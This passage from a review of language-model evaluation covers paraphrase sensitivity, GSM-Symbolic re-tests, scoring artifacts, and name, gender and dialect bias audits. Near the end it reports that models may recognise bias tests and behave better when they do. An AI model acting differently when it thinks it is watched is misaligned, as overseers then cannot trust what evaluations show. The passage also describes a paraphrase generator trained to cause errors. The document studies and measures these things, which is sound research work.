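Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive significance testing would add little to their main point. They accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject the assumption that each answer has a fixed probability of being correct, like a coin toss. In their view, someone who truly understands a problem and solves it will solve it every time the names are changed, and someone who fails will fail every time. Gemma 2 9B was not this consistent even when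 only the names changed. This is a reasonable argument about flips on renamed problems, provided that the flips exceed the rerun baseline. It doesn't establish that accuracy fell, or that a model that sometimes makes mistakes is only imitating its training data.

The re-test was by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They ran 20 of the open models again and fitted a mixed-effects model to each one's answers, resampling whole templates 2,000 times. These are six of the results, where p is the probability of so large a change by chance:

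| Model | Originals | Variants | p | p, corrected for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Gemma 2 9B (base) | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77.0% | 69.9% | 0.078 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 7B | 48.0% | 47.7% | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 33.0% | 35.5% | 0.511 | 1.000 |

Eight of the 20 models changed significantly, all for the worse. Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false positive on average, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop was still significant. The other 12 results don't show that those models are robust, because with only 100 originals even a seven-point drop can miss significance, as it did for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5 points, which suggests a real and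 fairly general decline. This is weaker evidence than 19 independent results, because every model saw the same 100 originals, and if those happened to be easier than the variants, all the scores would fall together.

The originals did have smaller numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets and found that, at the size where the distributions differ most, the share of numbers up to that size is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. When they added number size to the mixed-effects model, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

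Larger numbers do not necessarily explain all four drops, however. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so the numbers may account for much of the change. For Gemma 2B, it moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, which was enough to cross the threshold but left most of the effect in place. A more direct check was to have the models write short Python programs and let the computer do the arithmetic. Phi-2's 20-point drop then disappeared, with scores of 63% on the originals and 67% on the variants, so that model's problem was probably arithmetic.

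In a second experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause meant to be irrelevant to each problem, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's score fell from 95% to 63%. Chance was not a plausible explanation, and Ivanova and colleagues found the drop significant for every model. But a significance test can't show that the clauses were in fact irrelevant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release them.

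*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new clauses, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell about as far as before. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total. On the 117 accepted items, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. A more lenient check that kept 36% of the clauses gave the same result. The original clauses may have been better than the new ones, and the filter may have removed the most distracting clauses along with the ambiguous ones. Until someone can inspect the original clauses, the 32-point drop is weak evidence that GPT-4o could not ignore irrelevant information.

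## What rewording reveals about language models

When a tester rewords every question in a benchmark, a language model's average score usually changes by only a few points, but many of its individual answers change. According to Faghih and colleagues, Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only the format of a prompt could move a score by up to 76 points. That was an extreme case among models that are now old, and recent studies have found much smaller changes in average scores.

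### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-4.1. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). Each paraphrase had to share less than 80% of its words with the original question and pass the entailment and judge checks described earlier. The models answered without random sampling.

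Rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points, and by 7.3 at most. The researchers then compared the grade of each original answer with the most common grade across all wordings. The results for GPT-4.1, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Average over all wordings | Questions whose grade changed | Questions with conflicting grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
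| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 |

The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, had the highest rates. Its grade changed on 23% of MATH-500 questions, and its grades conflicted on almost 48% of GSM8K questions.

For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, gains and losses cancelled out. It got 16.9% of questions right in the original wording and the same share right by majority grade, yet the grade changed on 23.1% of questions. Some of these changes involved the "not attempted" grade. The model lost 33.8% of its right answers and gained 6.9% of the rest. As shares of all questions, that makes

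0.169 × 0.338 ≈ 0.057 lost and 0.831 × 0.069 ≈ 0.057 gained.

The grade changed to or from "correct" on about 11% of questions. On another 12%, the model switched between answering wrongly and declining to answer.

GPT-4.1 answered 58.5% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in every wording and 85.7% in at least one. Its strict accuracy on GSM8K is uncertain because it is 70% in one table of the paper and 87% in another.

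Faulty paraphrases account for some of the instability. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, agreement with people rose to about 98%. The share of changed grades fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but didn't fall for Qwen3 0.6B. This suggests that bad paraphrases caused perhaps a third to a half of the stronger models' changed grades in school mathematics.

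*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found a similar pattern in four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of diseased tissue. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed 8 to 23% of their answers.

### Model size and extended reasoning

The Qwen3 models come in six sizes, and each can either answer directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning. The table covers four of the sizes and gives the percentage of questions whose grade changed, first without the reasoning and then with it.

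| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 9.1 → 28.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 20.3 → 18.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 16.3 → 20.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 15.0 → 20.5 |

Larger models were generally steadier. Reasoning helped at every size on three of the benchmarks, but on SimpleQA it made four of the six models less steady. Reasoning can correct calculation errors but can't supply facts the model never learned, such as a birth date. None of these models answered more than 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so most of their changes there were between a wrong answer and no answer.

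Reasoning also didn't help on at least one other benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a follow-up, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) switched on reasoning in Qwen3 models, and average accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.0 points. The share of questions that the models answered correctly in every wording fell more, by 10.9 points.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, conclude instead that strong models' scores depend most on wording. They tested eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on an average of 20 rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording and only 38.2% in every wording.

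Even rare failures could produce the low figure. A model that failed independently on just 4.5% of wordings would solve all 21 versions of only about 38% of problems (0.955²¹ ≈ 0.38). The claim about strong models also partly reflects how the measure is calculated, which is by subtracting the share of problems with a gain from the share with a loss. A model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points but lose up to 93. People did not check the rewordings, and a few of the edit types, such as removing content, could easily change a problem.

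### Having the model paraphrase the question first

If a model can answer a question correctly only when it is worded in certain ways, it might do better after seeing several wordings. Faghih and colleagues tested this by telling models to write a few paraphrases of a question, use them to work out what the user meant, and then give one answer. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models answered more questions correctly. The table shows the percentages for four of them before and after the change of prompt.

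| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |

The gains are small, and for some models they came with many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3 points and its incorrect answers by 29, mainly because it stopped declining to answer. The share of its attempts that were correct fell from 19% to 15%, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly, from 44% to 45%. A fair test of the remedy would compare it with a prompt that only encourages the model to guess.

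### When a familiar phrase passes for knowledge

Some sensitivity to wording comes from the way testers score multiple-choice questions. One method that takes little compute is to calculate the probability the model assigns to each option's text after the question, instead of having the model write an answer. The most probable option counts as the model's answer. But this probability depends on the words as well as the meaning. Suppose the right answer could be worded as "speed of movement" or "the rate of the motion", and the model assigns 0.010 to the first wording, 0.002 to the second and 0.005 to a wrong option (invented figures). The model passes only if the benchmark's author chose the first wording.

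Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, isolated this effect by controlling the training data. They trained a billion-parameter model on ordinary English documents and another on the same documents translated into Spanish and back, so the training data contained the same facts in different words. Under standard scoring, the first model still did better, by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and by 4.4 points on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense continuations of a text.

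Their remedy, ParaEval, has Claude Opus 4.6 write up to five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong, and gives each option the score of its most probable version:

score(option) = the largest value of log P(version | question) over all versions.

ParaEval reduced the gap on ARC-Easy to 0.1 points and left a gap of 1.3 points in the other direction on HellaSwag. Between English and Spanish models of up to 8 billion parameters, it cut gaps of as much as 3.8 points to about half a point or less. It also narrowed the gaps between English and Spanish scores for open models of 70 and 120 billion parameters.

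Another experiment paraphrased only the right answer and kept its most probable version. Accuracy on ARC rose by 8 to 14 points (the paper's summary gives 5 to 8). Part of that gain is automatic, because the right answer gets several chances to score well and each wrong one gets only one. ParaEval avoids this by treating all options alike, and it lowered some scores. The English model did slightly worse on ARC-Easy, apparently because awkward phrasing had made some wrong options easy to reject.

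These results apply to scoring by probability. A chat model that writes out its answer can avoid the problem, but searching that answer for one exact string creates a similar one. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of their apparent sensitivity to these two scoring methods. When a language model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates.

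### Emotional wording in mathematics problems

Benchmark questions are usually calm in tone, but users may be angry or frightened. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) trained a small model to rewrite 900 school mathematics and science problems in six emotional tones without changing the quantities. A program compared the numbers, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the meaning, and people reviewed the cases it flagged. The researchers also had their model remove the added emotion without access to the original problem.

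In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8, at 18 miles per hour, so he ends up 54 miles from home. Qwen2.5 3B solved the original version. When the wording expressed disgust, with a "revolting" drive and a "pathetic" speed, the model answered 234 miles, the total distance driven.

The table shows the average accuracy on GSM8K.

| Models | Original | Emotional | Emotion removed |
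|---|---|---|---|
| 12 open models, 1B to 72B | 78.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| 6 frontier models | 96.5% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 97.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

Across all three benchmarks in the study, disgust lowered accuracy the most (6.4 points on average) and joy the least (1.9). Rewriting the problems in archaic or bureaucratic language caused no drop, while adding unpleasant details without any emotional words lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. For the weaker models, this is good evidence that emotional or repellent content is distracting in itself. GPT-5.4 lost only 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the benchmark and prompt. On GSM8K, removing the emotion didn't restore any of GPT-5.4's lost accuracy, so something else about the rewriting may have caused the drop.

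### Paraphrases trained to cause errors

Yu and colleagues trained their paraphrase generator, Hallucination-R1, in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it for questions that kept the original meaning, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, and differed from its other attempts. In the second, the paraphrase also had to make Qwen2.5 3B, which had answered the original question correctly, give a wrong answer. A change of meaning reduced the reward to zero.

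The researchers then tested eight models on the paraphrases, giving each model only paraphrases of questions it had originally answered correctly. The table shows the share of these questions on which a paraphrase led to a wrong answer.

| Model | SimpleQuestions, one paraphrase | SimpleQuestions, any of five | TruthfulQA, one paraphrase | TruthfulQA, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.8% | 73.7% | 45.5% | 85.8% |
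| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% | 71.1% | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

Training the small generator improved its paraphrases mainly by making more of them valid. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model given the same instructions but no special training, wrote paraphrases that made Qwen2.5 7B fail on 50.8% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 45.5% for the trained generator. However, more of DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases also passed the check of meaning (97.7% against 87.5%). Dividing each failure rate by the corresponding pass rate gives 52% for both, so a valid paraphrase from the trained generator was about as likely to cause a failure as one from DeepSeek-V3.

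GPT-5's rates are low enough for faulty paraphrases to matter. Human checkers accepted about 4 percentage points fewer of the single paraphrases in a sample than the automatic judge accepted in the full set. If that difference is real, faulty paraphrases that the judge accepted could account for much of GPT-5's 6.2% rate on TruthfulQA.

The paraphrases were also useful as training data. After fine-tuning on them, Qwen3 8B answered 17% of SimpleQuestions items correctly in every wording, up from 6%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38% to 35%. The share answered correctly in every wording rose by a similar amount on paraphrases written by other models. By this measure, fine-tuning did not add factual knowledge, but it made the model's correct answers more consistent across wordings.

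### How far the results apply to current models

Most of the large effects come from small or old models. GPT-4.1 was the strongest model in the first study by Faghih and colleagues, and Thakur and colleagues tested no model above 34 billion parameters. Janeiro and colleagues used models of at most 8 billion parameters in their controlled training experiments. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 were much steadier than the smaller models in the same tests, and both are older than the best models of late 2026.

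Strong models are also sensitive to rewording, however. Janeiro and colleagues cite *Brittlebench*, which found that frontier models' performance fell by up to 12% when prompts were changed without altering their meaning. In the follow-up by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-5.4-Mini had almost the same average accuracy across wordings as the tiny Qwen3 1.7B on BFCL, a test of calling software tools. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points more likely to succeed on all five wordings, but 6.8 points less likely to succeed on at least one.

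*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) reports a more reassuring result. It found no reliable shift in four models' choices when questions about whom or what to protect were paraphrased. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash screened the paraphrases. The questions test preferences rather than correct answers, and individual choices could have changed even though the averages stayed steady.

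### Why wording matters

A language model's answers could change with the wording for any of five reasons. For each one, the table gives an experiment that would help to tell that reason apart from the others.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised benchmark wording | Write new questions after the model's training ended, each in several wordings, and call one the original at random | The original wording has an advantage in old questions but not in new ones |
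| Surface cues learned in training | Train two models on the same facts in different styles, then test both models in both styles | Each model does better in its own style |
| Unstable recall | Add the required fact to the prompt | The answers stop changing |
| Scoring errors | Grade the same saved answers by another method | The changes disappear without a new run |
| Run-to-run variation | Run each wording several times | Repeats of one wording differ as often as answers to different wordings |

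The clearest evidence concerns whether random variation between runs explains the effect of rewording. Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and drew five random answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for repeated answers. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of questions right. With random sampling switched off, repeated runs still differed in up to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% for different wordings. Variation between runs therefore explains part of the disagreement between wordings, but usually not most of it.

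Scoring errors clearly explain a large part of the older results on multiple-choice tests. They are less likely to explain the factual answers in the first study by Faghih and colleagues, who accepted a grade only if at least three of four judge models agreed on it.

Memorisation is harder to assess. All 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on GSM8K when the researchers averaged over all wordings, as one would expect if the models had seen the published questions in training. But people disagreed with the automatic checks on about 8% of the GSM8K pairs, and faulty paraphrases could also cause a drop of that size. Faghih and colleagues argue against memorisation because models often fail on the original and succeed on a paraphrase. This rules out memorisation as the only cause, but it could still add to the losses. The archaic and bureaucratic rewrites in *TEMPER* are better evidence against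 memorisation, since they changed the published wording without lowering accuracy.

The training experiment by Janeiro and colleagues is strong evidence that familiar phrasing, a surface cue, affects the probability a model gives to an answer. It is weaker evidence that phrasing affects written answers. Their English and Spanish models were 5.3 points apart on ARC-Easy when scored by probability, but scored 33.1% and 33.2% when they had to write out their answers.

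Unstable recall fits the factual results best. GPT-4.1 answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording, 49% in at least one wording and 25% in all of them. To allow for lucky guesses, Faghih and colleagues compared answers to five wordings with five randomly sampled answers to a single wording. Varying the wording significantly raised the chance of at least one correct answer in the same 11 of 12 combinations. Across all 12, the increase ranged from 1.1 to 9.7 points. Some wordings evidently help a model find an answer it would miss if asked the same way repeatedly. In mathematics, where the problem supplies the facts, errors in reading or reasoning are a more plausible cause.

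## Swapping names, genders and dialects to find bias

An invariance test becomes a bias test when the edit changes only what signals a person's social group. For example, a tester might change only the name on a job application, from "Emily" to "Lakisha", and check whether the model still recommends an interview. One changed answer is weak evidence of bias, because models change some answers after almost any edit. The tester therefore compares many such pairs of applications and checks whether the changes tend to favour one group.

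Swapping names to test for bias is older than language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 study in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A later experiment at 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

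### Making the pairs

A tester can fill in templates, such as "<person> feels angry", or edit real documents. Templates are easier to control, but real documents are closer to the inputs the model will get in use. Real documents also contain more clues to change. Turning a male patient into a female one means changing the name, the title and every pronoun, and search-and-replace can't reliably swap pronouns, because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". A phrase like "his wife" is harder: "her wife" also changes the patient's apparent sexual orientation, while "her husband" changes a second person's gender. The tester has to choose one rule and apply it throughout, or leave such texts out.

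A name-swapping test needs a list of names for each group, and every text should appear equally often with names from each list. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report that one of their own side tests broke this rule by accidentally putting the Black names on weaker job applications. Five current models rated the applications from 1 to 5, and under one wording of the instructions, the average was 3.01 with Black names and 3.43 with White names. After the researchers reassigned the names so that each application had the same mix, the averages were 3.23 with Black names and 3.17 with White names.

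Dialect can signal a group without naming it. African American English has regular grammatical features, so a program can apply some of them as rules. For example, it can drop "is" to turn "she is tired" into "she tired", or use "finna" for something about to happen. But each rule applies only in certain contexts. In this dialect "be" marks a habit, so "my chest be hurting" means that it hurts regularly. A rule that replaced every "is" with "be" would turn a current pain into a recurring one, which might change the right advice. The alternative is to translate whole texts and have a native speaker check them.

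### The gap between groups and the flip rate

Suppose a model answers yes or no to n pairs of applications, where the two versions name a person from group A and one from group B. Let b be the number of pairs in which only A gets a yes, and c the number in which only B does. Then

gap = (b − c) / n and flip rate = (b + c) / n.

The gap measures whether the model favours a group, while the flip rate ignores the direction of the changes. Here are two invented models, each tested on 1,000 pairs:

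| | Only A gets a yes | Only B gets a yes | Flip rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 0 |
| Model 2 | 25 | 5 | 3% | 2 points in favour of A |

The first model is unreliable because one decision in five depends on the name, but it favours neither group overall. The second is much steadier but favours group A. The gap can never be larger than the flip rate, so a very low flip rate rules out a large bias. However, a model with a gap of zero may still flip often, and it may have biases that cancel out, such as preferring women as nurses and men as engineers. Testers should therefore also report the gap for each kind of job.

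Real models show the same contrast. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real US job postings and made four pairs of candidate profiles for each, identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. They asked 14 models whether to call each candidate. These are five of the results:

| Model | Only White name gets a yes | Only Black name gets a yes | Flip rate | Gap in favour of White names (points) |
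|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 |

GPT-oss-120b flipped five times as often as Gemma, but only Gemma's gap was statistically significant.

Some flips have causes other than race. Some may come from random variation between runs, which Gao and colleagues did not subtract, and others might also have occurred between two White names. A tester can allow for both by subtracting the flip rate for pairs of names from the same group.

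The correction for run-to-run variation can be large. Young and Matthews (2026) report, in a review of earlier work in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, that swapping a patient's gender changed 9.9 to 43.8% of emergency triage decisions, depending on the model. Another group found that clinical agents built on six models acted differently on 2.5 to 23.7% of reruns with the same input. The two studies used different tasks, so subtracting one range from the other would not be valid, but a flip rate of 10% with no rerun baseline is weak evidence of bias.

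### The first large tests

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates, such as "The conversation with <person> was <emotion word>". The templates were filled with 40 first names, half associated with African Americans and half with European Americans, and with pairs such as "my son" and "my daughter".

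They added the sentences to a competition for software that rates tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or positive sentiment. Fifty teams submitted 219 sets of ratings without knowing what the extra sentences were for. After correction for the number of tests, 167 of the 219 showed a significant gender gap and 186 a significant race gap. Most systems rated sentences with African American names higher for anger, fear and sadness, and lower for joy and positive sentiment. The average differences were at most 0.03, but one pair of sentences that differed only in gender got scores 0.34 apart. A simple system that learned only from the words in the training tweets also showed small gaps, so part of the bias probably came from those tweets.

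On the four emotions, someone who looked only at the gender gap would have judged some of the worst systems to be the fairest. In systems with no significant gap, the scores for the two versions of a sentence typically differed by 0.04 to 0.05, compared with less than 0.03 in the other systems. Most of the systems with no significant gap also did poorly on ordinary tweets.

CheckList, the general testing method described earlier, also tests for bias. According to Racharak and colleagues, its fairness tests change words that indicate gender or ethnicity and require the output to stay the same.

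### Dialect

The best-known test of dialect, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), adapted a technique from linguistics in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in African American English and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in standard American English. The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The data included 2,019 tweets with translations, as well as unpaired tweets in each dialect. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

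GPT-4 favoured words such as "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious" when asked about African Americans directly, but its top words were "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud" when dialect was the only cue. The models also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they chose conviction for 68.7% of texts in African American English and 62.1% of texts in standard English. For defendants described as guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

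These figures combine the translated pairs with unpaired tweets, which differ in content as well as dialect, but Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results for both. They also found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from standard English explained the stereotypes. Larger models showed stronger stereotypes about the dialect, although they were better at processing it. Training with human feedback made models' associations with African Americans more positive when the models were questioned directly, but had no clear effect on their associations with the dialect.

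*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models on requests for medical, salary and legal advice. It signalled the user's race by a name, dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. With names, the answers for Black and White users were nearly the same on average, but with dialect or a plain statement they often differed. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the gap depended on the signal.

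They also measured how far each signal moved the answers from those given without any signal. These shifts correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users signalled in the same way, but at only about 0.66 within the same group signalled in different ways. The kind of signal therefore mattered more than the group, and a model that passes a test with names may still fail one with dialect.

### Medical advice

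In medicine, swapping a patient's gender may change the right answer. A pregnancy test is sensible for a young woman with abdominal pain but not for a man with the same pain, so a model that changes its advice may be correct.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, dealt with this by removing cases that depend on sex, such as prostate and ovarian cancer. That left 61 of 100 messages from cancer patients and 147 of 175 health questions from Reddit. They made nine edits to each message and asked four models, including GPT-4, for advice. A small language model made the gender and tone edits, and a program made the others. The small model also read three decisions from each answer: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they should have a test or referral. The table shows the flip rates for five of the edits,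 in percentage points above the rate for plain reruns.

| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice about managing at home only slightly more often than typing errors did. Most of those changes are therefore better evidence of general instability than of gender bias, and Gourabathina and colleagues also describe the results as overall brittleness. Dramatic language had the largest effect, but it can make a symptom sound worse, which could justify different advice.

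They did report a gap between the sexes. After the program added extra spaces, for example, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. But the male and female patients were different people with different complaints, so the women's cases may have been harder. A cleaner test would compare each message with its gender-swapped version and count how often the models' answers changed in each direction.

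Removing cases by keyword also misses some that depend on sex, such as the abdominal pain above. In the follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had ten physicians judge the original and edited cases, with no physician seeing two versions of the same one. The researchers kept only the cases in which the majority's advice stayed the same after the edit. On these, averaged over two gender edits and two tone edits, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma 27B, 3.6 for GPT-4o and 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, though the researchers had selected these cases because the majority's advice was stable. This control makes it much less likely that the edits justified the models' changes, but unchanged advice on three yes-or-no decisions doesn't prove that two texts are medically equivalent.

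A recent audit of pain treatment found no consistent bias. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations and compared patients of four races and both sexes with a White man who had the same complaint. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and every difference in rated pain was demonstrably smaller than one point on a scale of 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because a smaller study in the paper could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on that choice, the White man received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93% of responses.

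### Hiring and lending

In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the only model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White names by 2.1 points, slightly more than the human employers did in the later field experiment. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of those gaps remained significant after correction. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations, probably due to changes in training after 2023. The evidence for a reversal is weak because the audit included only one older model, but this doesn't affect the results for the newer models.

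Vohra and Ravikiran found even less bias. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases, testing each profile with 40 different names. The models rated each profile, made a yes-or-no decision on it and ranked profiles in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Job applications with Black names scored about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, and the shares of Black and White candidates shortlisted differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

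A test that finds nothing may be too weak, so the researchers planted artificial gaps in the rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Large biases are therefore unlikely in these models under these conditions, but small ones remain possible.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports clear penalties in six open models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. Assertive, competitive language in job advertisements lowered the scores of female candidates, and coded exclusionary language lowered those of non-White candidates. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which the other two audits did not use for race. An audit that uses only names and neutral advertisements could miss such penalties.

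### What else a name signals

The names "Lakisha" and "Emily" may differ in more than race, since a name can also suggest class, age or nationality. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of class from those of race. An applicant rejected because of an assumption about class has still lost the job because of a name, so the distinction may make little difference to them, but it matters to anyone trying to find the cause.

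Testers can state the same age, citizenship and schooling in both versions, which leaves the model less to infer from the name. They can also choose names that people rate as similar in social class and equally foreign-sounding. As a further control, they can compare results for two sets of White names that suggest different classes. If the gap between those sets is as large as the racial gap, class may explain both.

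Name frequency may also explain a difference in the model's output. A rare name, like a misspelled word, may be split into several tokens, and the model will have seen it less often in training. If the Black names on a list are rarer than the White ones, the model may be responding to rarity rather than race. The tester can match the lists for frequency and number of tokens, or add rare White names and see whether the model treats them the same way as the Black names.

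Using many names prevents one odd name from deciding the result, but it doesn't correct an imbalance in name frequency. Tonneau and colleagues got almost identical results from three lists with few names in common. That is good evidence that the particular names didn't matter, but all three lists could share the same imbalance.

### Unnatural texts and recognisable tests

Templates can produce sentences that nobody would write. In one fairness test, Racharak and colleagues change the penguin in their question about Miami to "a female penguin", which has little to do with how a model treats women. It is better to start from real documents or to model the templates on them. For *FairFund-Bench*, a test of charitable aid, Lukk (2026) wrote 75 templates by hand after analysing the length, typical situations and stated causes of need in 1.3 million real fundraising appeals on GoFundMe.

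A model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual. In Lukk's study, 14 models divided $10,000 among several appeals. The average racial gap was $36 when the appeals differed only in the names, and $121 when Lukk disguised the test by also varying the people's situations. This is consistent with models showing less bias when they recognise a test, but an equal split is also the obvious answer when the appeals are otherwise identical.

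Vohra and Ravikiran tried to find out whether models rank applications equal because they recognise a bias test or because the applications' content is identical. The models always ranked four applications equal when they differed only in names associated with different races, and also when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of the sets as fairness or bias tests in both cases. The experiment did not separate recognition from identical content, so it can't show which one caused the ties.

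To disguise the comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran put four applications of different quality in each set and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models then described only 2% of the sets as fairness tests, and the rankings still showed no significant gap. The rotation was necessary because being listed first raised a candidate by about 0.11 places, which is at least comparable to the largest effect of race or gender measured in the rankings.

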